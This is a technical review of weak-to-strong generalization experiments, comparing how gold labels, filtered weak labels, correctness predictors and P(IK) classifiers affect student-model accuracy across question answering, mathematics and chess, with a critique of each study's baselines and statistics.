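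The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o-mini as an assistant, and Mallen and Belrose had to finetune it through OpenAI's service, which kept the model's existing output layer. OpenAI's post-training may also have made MMLU especially easy for the model. Mallen and Belrose consider the experiment weak evidence that the mixed regime exists at every scale but moves to smaller budgets as models improve.

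If that is right, a few dozen gold labels might be enough for the much stronger models of 2026 on familiar tasks, and there might be no range in which mixing is useful. Tasks poorly represented in pretraining could behave differently, because the student would have to learn something new from the gold labels, which usually takes more examples than bringing out knowledge it already has. Mallen and Belrose acknowledge that current language benchmarks mostly test abilities that pretraining covers well, and that all their tasks have only two possible answers.

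### Gold labels outside the budget

The budgets don't count the 8,000 gold labels used to train the supervisor. In the results table, a student trained on about 4,100 gold labels and no weak labels reached 87% accuracy, higher than with any mixture of the two. Someone who had the supervisor's training set would therefore do better to train the student directly on about half of it than to use the supervisor.

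Some of these gold labels may also have reached the student indirectly. Mallen and Belrose had the supervisor label a pool of up to 58,500 examples for the student's training and validation sets, and the pool included the 8,000 examples the supervisor had trained on. It had trained on their correct answers three times, so it probably labeled them more accurately than new examples. They make up about 14% of a full pool and a larger share of smaller ones. If the supervisor were right on 70% of new examples and 95% of those it trained on, the weak labels in a full pool would be about 73% accurate. The overlap would make weak labels look slightly more cost-effective than they'd be in practice, in both the weak-only runs and the mixtures.

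### Converting the results to PGR

Mallen and Belrose report accuracy, but PGR can't be calculated from their published numbers because they don't give the supervisor's accuracy on the test set. The 87% from about 4,100 gold labels could stand in for the strong ceiling. Their charts mark the average accuracy of the weak labels, but this was measured on the training data, and they caution that on some datasets the test questions come from a slightly different distribution. The weak labels' accuracy may also be inflated by examples the supervisor had already seen. EleutherAI did compute PGR for the same two models, but used the area under the ROC curve instead of accuracy and showed the values only in charts.

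If the supervisor scored between 60% and 70% on the test questions, the $257 mixture would have a PGR of roughly 41% to 63%, and a weak-only student with 74% accuracy would have a PGR of roughly 24% to 52%. Replacing some of the weak labels with 135 gold ones would then add at least 11 to 18 points of PGR with ordinary prompts, before correcting for having picked the best proportion. Burns and colleagues had earlier gained a similar amount, about 10 points, on their language datasets, but they used the gold labels of a whole test set to choose the checkpoint.

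### How many gold labels make weak ones unnecessary?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this design with newer supervisors and students. However, several studies of noisy labels address the closely related question of how many gold labels a model needs before weak labels stop helping.

Zhu and colleagues found that with 50 gold labels per class, weak training followed by gold training beat training on gold labels alone by less than 1% on six of eight datasets. They also found that on most of the classification tasks, training on ten gold labels per class worked better than using them to choose a checkpoint for one of the best weak-label methods. Someone with only a hundred gold labels might therefore gain more by finetuning on them than by using them to choose a checkpoint, at least for models like RoBERTa.

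*Stronger Than You Think* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that this conclusion came from easy datasets. In the same three-way comparison, gold labels alone caught up with fewer than 200 labels on four of six older tasks. On two harder tasks, sorting bank customers' questions into 77 types and product reviews into 31 categories, gold labels alone needed more than 1,000 labels to catch up. On a third, spotting unfair terms in consumer contracts, the two-stage method was still about 5% ahead when all 200 available gold labels had been used. A thousand labels spread over 77 classes is only 13 per class, so the number of classes explains part of the difference.

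These counts can't be compared directly with the $1,000 boundary, because both studies treat weak labels as free. Mallen and Belrose pay for weak and gold labels from the same budget, which should lower the point at which weak labels stop being worthwhile. Their boundary is still higher than the figure for most of the older tasks, perhaps because their questions require more reasoning and perhaps because their gold-only runs were unstable.

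With enough gold labels, adding weak labels can do harm. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a large model, trained on paired images and text, labeled medical images to train a much smaller network. The weak labels stopped helping at about 100 gold labels for tissue slides, 20 to 50 for skin images and 250 to 500 for chest X-rays. Above those numbers, adding weak labels lowered the smaller network's area under the ROC curve, by as much as 0.14 with their main labeling model.

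They turned this into a rule for deciding whether to use weak labels. The rule is to train a model on the gold labels alone and add the weak labels only if that model scores below the weak labeler on a small validation set. It correctly predicted whether adding weak labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 settings.

Weak-to-strong training would need a slightly different rule, because the student can become better than its supervisor. The natural version compares a student trained only on gold labels with one trained only on weak labels. Under this rule, and with Mallen and Belrose's results, one would buy weak labels at a budget of $257, where gold labels alone score at most 63% and weak labels alone at least 70%. One would skip them at $1,025, where gold labels alone score 80% and weak labels alone no more than 77%. Both answers roughly match the regimes in the main figure.

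### Does the order of training matter?

Mallen and Belrose always put the gold labels last, so their experiment can't show whether the order matters. *BARRAC* (2026), a study of sentiment in Arabic dialects, compares two ways of combining 100 gold labels with machine-generated examples. Training on the generated examples first and the gold labels second scored 63.93, about 3 points more than the best method that used both throughout. *BARRAC*'s explanation is that label noise persists in the final model when the two kinds are interleaved, whereas the two-stage method ends training on clean labels.

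Results from training on weak and gold labels together are mixed. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) reports that replacing 125 of 5,000 machine-generated examples with human-written ones reliably improved Llama-3 8B at checking facts and answering questions about a text. Adding 200 human examples usually helped as much as adding at least ten times as many generated ones. The human examples had natural questions as well as better labels, so the benefit can't all be due to label quality.

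Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to a newer fixed-budget test in *Human or Synthetic?* and found little or no benefit from mixing human and machine-made data. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on comparisons between pairs of responses. On their helpfulness task, a human comparison cost about 130 times as much as a machine-made one. They spent $13,000 on each mixture, 95% to 99% of it on human data. Averaged over two seeds, almost none of the mixtures beat the better of the two pure sources. For example, when Llama-3.1 8B was trained to summarize, its summaries beat reference summaries in 52% to 56% of comparisons with mixed data, 59% with human data alone, and up to 72% with machine-made data alone.

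This doesn't contradict the result at $257. The machine-made labels came from a 32-billion-parameter model, larger than any model being trained, so the supervision wasn't weak in the relevant sense. Even the smallest human share, 95% of the money, bought about 9,500 human examples, far more than the 135 gold labels in Mallen and Belrose's best mixture. Banerjee and colleagues also combined the two sources within each stage of training and didn't try putting the human data last.

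## Filtering weak labels with a correctness predictor trained on gold labels

Mallen and Belrose trained the student on their gold labels, whereas Uzunoğlu and colleagues used theirs to train the correctness predictor, which selects the weak labels for training the student. In most of their experiments, the student was about as accurate as one trained on the same number of gold labels, and they call the method "near-lossless".

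The predictor needs many gold labels, about 7,500 to 100,000 in the main experiments. The method is meant for cases where labels are plentiful for one dataset but scarce for a related one. For example, many moderately difficult math problems have labels, but few do at the level of AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

### How the filter works

1. The supervisor answers questions from a dataset that has gold labels.
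2. The experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
3. They record the supervisor's hidden state, which is the set of activations in its last layer, at the final token (word or piece of a word) of each answer. They then train a small network to predict the mark from the hidden state.
4. The supervisor labels new questions, and the predictor gives each label a score from 0 to 1, an estimate of the chance that it is correct.
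5. The student trains on the n labels with the highest scores.

The predictor is cheap to run, because the supervisor computes the hidden states anyway when it produces its labels.

### How many gold labels the predictor uses

Three measures show how good a predictor is. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error is the average gap between a score and the share of labels with about that score that are correct. Purity is the share of the n selected labels that are correct.

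| Task | Supervisor | Gold labels for the predictor | AUC | Calibration error | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | OLMo2-1B | About 100,000 (MMLU) | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.93 |
| Question answering | Qwen3-0.6B | About 100,000 (MMLU) | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Competition mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | About 7,500 (MATH), plus the MATH test set for calibration | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics, second experiment | Gemma3-1B | About 7,500 (GSM8K) | 0.84 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
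| Chess puzzles | OLMo2-1B | Probably 50,000 (Lichess) | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Chess puzzles | Qwen3-0.6B | Probably 50,000 (Lichess) | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Two of these entries are less certain than the others. Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't give the size of the gold set for the main chess predictors. They settled on 50,000 puzzles in preliminary tests, and a later test with that number gives the same AUC of 0.91. They say they trained the predictor for the Gemma supervisor on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but one of their tables lists MATH instead. GSM8K has 7,473 training questions, according to *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026).

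Only the chess experiments varied the number of gold labels. The predictor's AUC was 0.76 with 100 gold puzzles, 0.84 with 1,000, 0.89 with 10,000 and 0.96 with 50,000, measured on a different set of puzzles from the one in the table. No students were trained using the predictors with fewer gold labels, so we don't know how many the method needs.

The predictor trained on 100 labels reached an AUC of 0.76, but it may have learned little more than which puzzles are easy. Another predictor, trained on 50,000 puzzles, reached 0.74 even though it used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the supervisor had written its move, and so could only estimate how likely the supervisor was to solve the puzzle.

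A small gold set might do better than this. Compressing the hidden state from 1,024 numbers to 16 lowered AUC only from 0.91 to 0.87. A predictor with 16 inputs should need far fewer examples, but the experimenters tried the compression only with 50,000.

### Question answering

The students trained on five multiple-choice benchmarks: ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge (school science), OpenBookQA (elementary science), SciQ and SocialIQA. For each benchmark, n was the number of training questions the supervisor had answered correctly, capped at 2,000. This requires the target benchmark's gold labels, though only to set n. All the methods, including training on gold labels, used the same n.

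The table shows percent accuracy, averaged over the five benchmarks. The first column of figures gives the average for all eight students, two of which were the same size as their supervisor.

| Labels used to train the student | Eight students | OLMo2-13B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| Random weak labels (naive training) | 71.8 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| Supervisor most confident | 71.9 | 75.1 | 85.7 |
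| Supervisor most confident, with five examples in its prompt | 73.4 | 77.9 | 86.5 |
| Two supervisors agree | 72.0 | 76.7 | 85.1 |
| Highest reward-model score | 71.2 | 78.4 | 86.1 |
| Highest correctness-predictor score | 74.2 | 80.9 | 87.1 |
| Gold labels | 74.3 | 81.2 | 87.0 |

The correctness predictor did best on average and nearly matched gold labels. Ordinary confidence filtering was hardly better than choosing weak labels at random, much as Burns and colleagues had found when the labels weren't very poor. The reward models did worse than random selection on average, even though the experimenters used the best public model for each benchmark.

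For anyone with only a few gold labels, the most interesting alternative to the correctness predictor is the confidence filter with five worked examples in the supervisor's prompt. Its gain over naive training was nearly two-thirds as large as the predictor's, and it used five gold labels instead of about 100,000. It is unclear from the description of the tests whether these students also saw the examples when they were tested. If they did, that could explain part of the gain.

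Two results on OpenBookQA also raise the predictor's average, accounting for about 40% of its total advantage over naive training. Naive training lowered OLMo2-13B's accuracy from 65.4% to 54.2%, while filtered labels raised it to 78.8%. OLMo2-7B gained 13.6 points from filtering.

### A likely overlap with the target questions

Uzunoğlu and colleagues present this as a test of transfer, in which the predictor learns from one benchmark and works on others without further training. That description may not be true for three of the five benchmarks.

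MMLU has only 15,908 questions (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, 2020), so most of the 100,000 gold labels must come from elsewhere. The likely source is an auxiliary training set that researchers use alongside MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues finetuned some of their models on the training data of UnifiedQA, a general question-answering model. According to *UnifiedQA* (2020), the multiple-choice part of that data comes from four datasets, including ARC and OpenBookQA. If the auxiliary set is the same data, the predictor trained on answers to ARC and OpenBookQA questions, perhaps the same questions whose weak labels it later scored.

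The predictor's AUC on each benchmark fits this explanation well. The gains in the table are in percentage points of student accuracy, averaged over the eight students.

| Benchmark | AUC, OLMo2-1B supervisor | AUC, Qwen3-0.6B supervisor | Gain over naive training | Gain over confidence with five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 0.997 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
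| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 0.851 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 0.761 | 1.5 | Less than 0.1 |

An AUC of 1.000 on OpenBookQA is hard to believe for a predictor that has never seen the questions, especially when the supervisors get fewer than 40% of the test questions right. Predictors trained and tested on separate parts of the same benchmark averaged only 0.82. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the higher average for MMLU to its size, since the other benchmarks have 10 to 100 times fewer labels. But size alone doesn't explain why the predictor is almost perfect on exactly the three benchmarks that UnifiedQA's training data covers.

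SciQ and SocialIQA are therefore the better test of transfer. When I pool the two benchmarks and all eight students, students trained on labels filtered by the predictor achieved 99% of the improvement that gold labels produced, compared with 96% for the confidence filter with five examples and 83% for naive training. Filtered weak labels are almost as good as the same number of gold labels on these two tasks, but the 100,000-label predictor hardly improves on the five-example filter.

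### Mathematics

For competition problems, the predictor was trained on MATH and then scored the supervisor's answers to OMNI-MATH, a harder collection. The students trained on the selected problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the student writes several solutions to each problem and training reinforces those whose final answer matches the label. The first four rows below give accuracy on AIME problems. The last row comes from a separate experiment that used 500 selected MATH problems and measured accuracy on MATH-500.

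| Supervisor and student | Before training | Naive | Supervisor's confidence | Correctness predictor | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B | 10.9 | 19.6 | 20.7 | 22.0 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.0 | 25.6 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 26.8 | 27.3 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| Gemma3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.8 | 43.0 | 41.3 | 51.1 | 51.7 |

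The filtered AIME students achieved 89% to 92% of the improvement from gold labels, even though about 30% of their labels were wrong. Most of this improvement did not depend on the filter, because naive training already achieved 73% to 85%. In three of the four cases, filtering added less than a point.

Qwen models are known to improve at mathematics under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correct answers. Llama models are much less prone to this, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran an experiment with them. In that experiment, naive training and both kinds of confidence filtering lowered the student's accuracy, while filtering with the correctness predictor raised it by 5.3 points. This is the best evidence from mathematics tasks that the choice of labels matters, but it comes from only one pair of models, and an accuracy near 50% on 500 questions has a standard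 error of about 2.2 points.

The published recovery for this student is 92.2%, but the formula for recovery gives 89.3% (the printed figure matches PGR instead).

A good reward model may make the predictor unnecessary. Ranking the supervisor's answers with a 72-billion-parameter mathematics reward model gave 23.3% for the Qwen3-4B student, more than either the predictor or gold labels. With the Qwen3-4B supervisor, this ranking gave 27.5%, slightly less than the predictor.

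### Chess: a supervisor that starts at 0%

Before finetuning, all the models scored 0% on chess puzzles, so their labels would be useless for supervision. They had to write out the best move from a text description of the board, and they often failed to produce a valid move.

The experimenters therefore finetuned each supervisor briefly on 10,000 gold puzzles, separate from the students' puzzles. This raised OLMo2-1B to 28.5% and Qwen3-0.6B to 6.9%. The finetuned supervisors then labeled a larger pool of Lichess puzzles, and the predictor picked 50,000 of these weak labels, over 90% of them correct.

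| Student | Supervisor | Naive | Supervisor's confidence | Correctness predictor | 50,000 gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | OLMo2-1B | 37.0 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 52.9 |
| OLMo2-13B | OLMo2-1B | 38.3 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-0.6B | 22.1 | 23.0 | 25.4 | 23.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-0.6B | 27.0 | 36.9 | 35.4 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 33.7 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-0.6B | 38.1 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 39.9 |

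Three of the four larger Qwen students did better with filtered weak labels than with gold ones, by as much as 4.2 points. The larger OLMo students did 12 to 13 points worse with filtered labels than with gold ones, although their supervisor was more accurate than Qwen's and their predictor slightly better. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say only that the OLMo family is less reliable in this domain.

Recovery is a generous measure here because every student starts at 0%. It therefore equals the student's accuracy divided by the accuracy from gold labels, and part of the gain comes from learning to write a valid move. OLMo2-13B has a recovery of 76%, although its accuracy is 13 points below what it reaches with gold labels.

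A supervisor that is right 6.9% of the time would need a pool of about 690,000 puzzles to supply 50,000 mostly correct labels. The predictor's reported errors are too large for a well-calibrated predictor on data where only 6.9% of labels are correct, so the supervisor was probably right more often on the pool than on the test. If a quarter of the labels were right, 190,000 puzzles would be enough. Filtering makes sense when unlabeled questions are this plentiful, but it would not make up for a poor supervisor with only a few thousand questions to label.

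### Turning students into supervisors

A student trained on filtered labels can become the supervisor for a larger student. Uzunoğlu and colleagues did this with chess, going from Qwen3-0.6B through the 1.7B, 4B and 8B models to Qwen3-14B. The final student scored 48.2%, compared with 44.1% when Qwen3-0.6B supervised it directly and 46.1% when Qwen3-8B did. A chain without filtering reached 39.1%, so most of the improvement depends on the predictor.

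The benefit of the chain grew with each step, from 1.5 points for the 4B student to 2.1 for the 8B and 4.1 for the 14B. Each new supervisor has different hidden states, so each step needs a new predictor and gold puzzles to train it on. The experimenters don't say whether they reused the same puzzles each time. They tried the chain only on chess, because Lichess has enough puzzles for several rounds, and only with the Qwen models, for which filtering had worked well.

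### Why weak labels sometimes beat gold ones

Uzunoğlu and colleagues offer three explanations, all based on the chess experiments, for how a student could learn more from labels with a few percent of errors than from labels with none. They tested two of these explanations by training more students.

| Puzzles and labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random puzzles, weak labels | 22.1 | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
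| Random puzzles matched for difficulty, weak labels | 24.8 | 29.7 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| Filtered puzzles, weak labels | 25.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Filtered puzzles, gold labels | 24.8 | 35.3 | 36.2 | 43.6 |
| Random puzzles, gold labels | 23.0 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |

The first explanation is that the filter favors easy puzzles, which may be better training material. Training on randomly chosen puzzles with the same mix of difficulty ratings as the filtered set recovered most of the gain for the 1.7B student and about a third for the 4B student. It made the two largest students worse, so easy puzzles alone can't explain the results for larger students.

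Second, some of the "wrong" labels are good moves. About 5% of the selected moves differed from the gold label. According to the chess engine Stockfish, many of these were at least as strong as the labeled move, and about two-thirds led to a winning mate. Replacing them with the gold moves lowered all four students' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.8 points.

The last two rows of the table are the most informative, because both use only gold labels and differ only in the puzzles. Qwen3-14B scored 3.7 points higher when trained on the filtered puzzles than on random ones, so most of its lead over the gold-label student came from which puzzles it trained on. Someone with gold labels for the whole pool could have had the same benefit. But the 4B and 8B students scored slightly lower when trained on the filtered puzzles than on random ones.

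The third explanation concerns gradients, the adjustments each example makes to the student during training. Gradients from filtered examples pointed in more similar directions than those from other examples. This similarity could make training more efficient, but it might also be a side effect of choosing easier and more uniform puzzles. The experimenters didn't test whether it causes the gains.

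### When the task format changes

The predictor fails when the new task has a different format. A predictor trained on chess moves had an AUC of 0.56 on multiple-choice questions, barely better than chance. The researchers also trained a general predictor on about a million examples of whether the supervisor had guessed the next token correctly, but it was unreliable on multiple-choice questions too.

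The gold labels therefore have to come from a task with the same kind of question and answer. It is a separate question whether predictors can transfer more widely when they judge what the student knows rather than what the supervisor knows.

A new task also raises the problem of how many labels to keep, since the experimenters set n with gold labels that a real user wouldn't have. They propose choosing a cutoff score with a small gold set from the target task. For each possible cutoff, they calculate an upper bound on the share of wrong labels:

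upper bound = observed error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m)

Here m is the number of gold examples that score above the cutoff, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. The rule keeps as many labels as possible while keeping the bound at or below 10%. With 3,000 gold puzzles and δ = 0.1, it kept 16% of a pool of chess puzzles, and fewer than 10% of those labels were wrong.

Even with no observed errors, at least 116 gold examples must score above the cutoff to bring the upper bound on the error rate down to 10%. If 16% of examples score that high, this takes about 730 gold labels, so a "small" gold set may not be enough. The guarantee also holds only for a cutoff chosen in advance. With a correction for the 3,000 cutoffs tried, the lowest bound was about 15%, so no cutoff met the 10% target.

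### How close to lossless?

Uzunoğlu and colleagues call a result near-lossless if a statistical test can't distinguish the student trained on filtered weak labels from the one trained on gold labels. Over all 21 comparisons, the filtered student was significantly better in 5, significantly worse in 7, and not clearly different in the other 9.

Their test is one-sided, and they chose its direction after seeing which student had scored higher. After doubling the p-values to correct for this, the filtered student is significantly better in 3 cases and significantly worse in 4, with no clear difference in 14. All three significant differences in question answering disappear, including the one in the filter's favor. But failing to find a difference doesn't show that the two methods are equally good, particularly on small test sets.

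The test also treats each trained student as fixed, so it doesn't account for chance differences between training runs. These could be substantial in chess, where Qwen3-4B scored 38.7% after training on 25,000 gold puzzles but 36.3% after training on 50,000. If a score can drop 2.4 points when the training data doubles, the filter's leads of 1.0 and 2.4 points for the 8B and 1.7B students are weak evidence that filtering helps. The 4.2-point lead for Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence.

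A larger problem is that the gold-label students trained on only n examples, while the filter selected its n from the whole pool. If the supervisors did as well on ARC-Challenge's 1,119 training questions as on the test, n was about 370 for OLMo2-1B and 520 for Qwen3-0.6B, so the gold-label students trained on less than half of the available questions. In mathematics, the filter selected between 416 and 561 problems from at least 2,749. The comparison shows that a filtered weak label can be about as useful for training as a gold one, but not that weak supervision matches a fully labeled dataset.

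The comparison also doesn't account for the gold labels used to train the predictor. A fair gold-only baseline would train the student directly on those labels, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues don't report one for any task. In mathematics, they could easily run one by training the student on the 7,500 MATH problems and testing it on AIME.

For chess, the last column of the table gives a reasonable estimate of the missing baseline, in which the student trains directly on the predictor's gold labels, though it leaves out the 10,000 gold puzzles that trained the supervisor. The predictor's gold puzzles came from the same source as the student's, and there were probably 50,000 of them, the same number that the gold-label students trained on. By this estimate, using the gold labels to filter was much worse than training on them directly for the larger OLMo students, clearly better for Qwen3-14B, and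 about as good for the other Qwen students.

Direct training would work very poorly with only 100 or 1,000 gold puzzles. Qwen3-4B scored 1.6% after training on 1,000, whereas a predictor trained on 1,000 still had an AUC of 0.84. Filtering might therefore have its largest advantage in this range, provided that the supervisor could already write valid moves. The researchers didn't train students with so few gold puzzles. They also didn't try finetuning a filtered student on the gold puzzles used to train the predictor, though anyone using the method for chess would already have them.

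## Gold labels taken from other tasks

Uzunoğlu and colleagues predicted whether the supervisor's answers were right. Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li of Alibaba's Tongyi Lab instead try to predict which questions the student can answer correctly, in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They train a classifier on gold labels from one dataset and use it while the student trains on another. When the classifier predicts that the student will be right, the student trains on its own answer rather than the weak label.

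If this works, someone who has no extra gold labels for a new task could borrow them from an old benchmark. The method beat naive training in every comparison, but choosing between labels may not be the reason, because the borrowed gold labels also train the student directly.

### How the method works

The student is Qwen-14B, and the supervisor is either GPT-2 or Qwen-1.8B. The target tasks are SciQ, CosmosQA and BoolQ. In SciQ and CosmosQA, each example pairs a question with a proposed answer, and the model judges whether the answer is correct. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. The supervisor trains on up to 10,000 gold labels from the target task, so only the additional gold labels come from other tasks.

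1. The student answers questions from an auxiliary dataset with gold labels, with four worked examples in its prompt. In the main experiments this dataset is ARC, the collection of school science questions.
2. The experimenters mark each answer right or wrong.
3. They add an output layer to the student and train the whole model to predict the mark from the question. The prediction is called P(IK), for "probability that I know".
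4. On the target task, questions with a P(IK) above 0.8 get the student's own answer as their label. The others keep their weak labels, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar examples.
5. The student trains on these labels and on the ARC marks at the same time, with equal weight on the two losses.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic introduced P(IK) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) to study whether models can recognize the limits of their own knowledge.

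### Smoothing a weak label

The adjustment in step 4 is called graph smoothing, because it treats the examples in a training batch as a network in which similar examples have stronger links:

smoothed label = α × weak label + (1 − α) × Σ aⱼ × labelⱼ

aⱼ = exp(z · zⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(z · zₖ / τ)

Here z is the example's vector of final-layer activations, and z · zⱼ measures its similarity to example j. The weights aⱼ add up to 1. Lang and colleagues set α to 0.9 and τ to 0.1 throughout.

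Suppose the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 30% chance of being correct, and the example has two neighbors. One has a similarity of 0.9 and a label of 1, taken from the student's answer. The other has a similarity of 0.8 and a weak label of 0.6. The weights are proportional to exp(9) and exp(8), so they are 0.73 and 0.27, and the neighbors' average label is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.6 = 0.89. The smoothed label is 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.36.

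Taken literally, the formula also counts the example as one of its own neighbors. Because the example's similarity to itself is 1, it would get two-thirds of the weight, and the smoothed label would be only 0.32.

Either way, smoothing can't move a label by more than 0.1. It can change which answer has the higher probability only if the supervisor's probability was already between about 0.44 and 0.56, so it can't correct a weak label that is confidently wrong.

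### Results on three tasks

The table gives PGR in percent. Lang and colleagues compared their method with naive training, the confidence loss and four other modified losses, none of which uses the ARC labels. The "best alternative" column shows whichever of these six scored highest on each task.

| Supervisor | Target task | Naive training | Confidence loss | Best alternative | Selective method | Accuracy gain over naive, in points |
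|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 46.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 64.8 | 5.4 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 3.9 | −10.8 | 5.5 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 21.4 | 27.5 | 30.7 | 35.2 | 3.1 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 44.8 | 59.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 17.6 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 40.7 | 2.5 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 21.2 | 20.9 | 36.1 | 44.6 | 2.5 |

PGR rises more with the Qwen supervisor, which is closer to the ceiling, but accuracy rises more with GPT-2.

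Every method does badly on BoolQ when GPT-2 is the supervisor. One reason may be that GPT-2's labels were poor. It scored 64.9%, and *BoolQ* (2019) reports that the answer to 62% of the training questions is "yes". Unless Lang and colleagues rebalanced the two classes, GPT-2 was hardly better than a model that always answers "yes".

Some leads over the best alternative are tiny. On BoolQ with the Qwen supervisor, the selective method is ahead by 0.06 percentage points of accuracy, or about two questions out of 3,200. Lang and colleagues call their improvements significant, but they don't report a statistical test, error bars or the number of random seeds. They built their experiments on code released by Burns and colleagues. According to its documentation, that code is not well tested, and it reproduces the original findings qualitatively with large gaps in model size and multiple seeds.

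### What the gold labels contribute

Lang and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using the Qwen supervisor. The figures are again PGR in percent.

| Version | ARC gold labels | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive training | No | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Smoothing only | No | 63.1 | 30.6 | 21.1 |
| Multi-task training | Yes | 64.4 | 33.1 | 29.7 |
| Selection without smoothing | Yes | 67.0 | 38.1 | 37.7 |
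| Full method | Yes | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

PGR falls most when they remove the classifier and keep only smoothing, so they conclude that knowing what the student knows matters most. But removing the classifier also removes the ARC gold labels, so this result can't show whether the benefit comes from selecting labels or from training on more gold data.

The multi-task version helps to separate the two. Its student has one output layer that learns P(IK) from the ARC gold labels and another that learns the target task from all the weak labels. It doesn't use the classifier's predictions to choose labels, and it doesn't use smoothing. This version achieves 19.6 of the full method's 26.0-point gain over naive training on SciQ, 15.6 of 23.1 points on BoolQ, and 8.5 of 23.4 on CosmosQA. Letting the classifier select labels adds 2.6, 5.0 and 8.0 points, respectively, and smoothing adds the rest.

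So most of the improvement on SciQ and BoolQ can be achieved without selecting any labels. This is probably because predicting P(IK) on a true-or-false question is almost the same task as answering it. If the student predicts that an answer is correct and the classifier predicts that the student is wrong, the answer is probably incorrect. Training on the ARC marks may therefore teach the student to recognize correct answers in general, which helps on the target task because both output layers share the rest of the model.

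This reading fits six SciQ examples that Lang and colleagues use to illustrate the classifier. The three with a P(IK) of 99.6% all propose a correct answer, such as "cancer" for the disease that occurs when the cell cycle is no longer regulated. The three with a P(IK) of about 13% all propose a wrong one, such as "acid snow" for what forms when nitrogen and sulfur oxides dissolve in rain. Lang and colleagues describe the low-scoring examples as harder problems, but the low scores may simply reflect the false answers.

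The examples also suggest that the method wastes information. On a question with two possible answers, a well-calibrated P(IK) of 13% means that the opposite of the student's answer is right 87% of the time. The Qwen supervisor scored lower than that on SciQ, at 83.8%, yet the method uses the supervisor's label.

The evidence from SciQ is weaker than the percentages make it look. The test set has 1,000 questions, and the gap between multi-task training and the full method is 0.6 points of accuracy, or about six questions. If the two students gave different answers to 10% of the questions, the standard error of that gap would be 1.0 point. The smoothing result is also odd, because changing labels by less than 0.1 shouldn't raise PGR by 18 points without any new gold labels. An unusually poor run of naive training would explain part of that increase and make every other version look better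 too.

The number of runs may even differ within the comparison. On SciQ, a single run on 1,000 questions would give a score that is a multiple of 0.1%. The full method's 90.60% fits that, but the three reduced versions score 89.86%, 89.98% and 90.23%, which may be averages over several runs.

CosmosQA gives the best evidence that the borrowed labels help. Smoothing alone has no effect there, while the ARC labels and selection together raise accuracy by 1.8 points over naive training. Selection also contributes most on this task, adding 8.0 points of PGR, which is less than one point of accuracy.

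Two simple baselines would show how much the weak labels matter. One is to train Qwen-14B to judge ARC answers directly and then test it on the target task. This is the closest equivalent to a gold-only baseline when the gold labels come from another task. The other is to prompt Qwen-14B with a few examples, without finetuning. Lang and colleagues plot this few-shot accuracy on several datasets to compare how difficult the datasets are, but don't include it as a baseline.

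### Size and choice of the auxiliary dataset

Lang and colleagues don't say how many auxiliary gold labels they used, but the sizes of the datasets give a rough idea. ARC has 3,370 training questions, according to *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (2018). CosmosQA has about 25,600, going by the totals in *Cosmos QA* (2019). *WinoGrande* (2019) reports 40,938 in the largest version of its dataset, which asks models to work out whom or what an ambiguous sentence refers to. Lang and colleagues sampled at most 20,000 examples from each target task and may have applied the same limit to the auxiliary datasets.

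| Auxiliary gold labels | Training questions available | SciQ accuracy | BoolQ accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, naive training | – | 88.10 | 80.85 |
| None, smoothing only | – | 89.86 | 82.28 |
| ARC | 3,370 | 90.60 | 83.39 |
| CosmosQA | About 25,600 | 90.70 | 83.20 |
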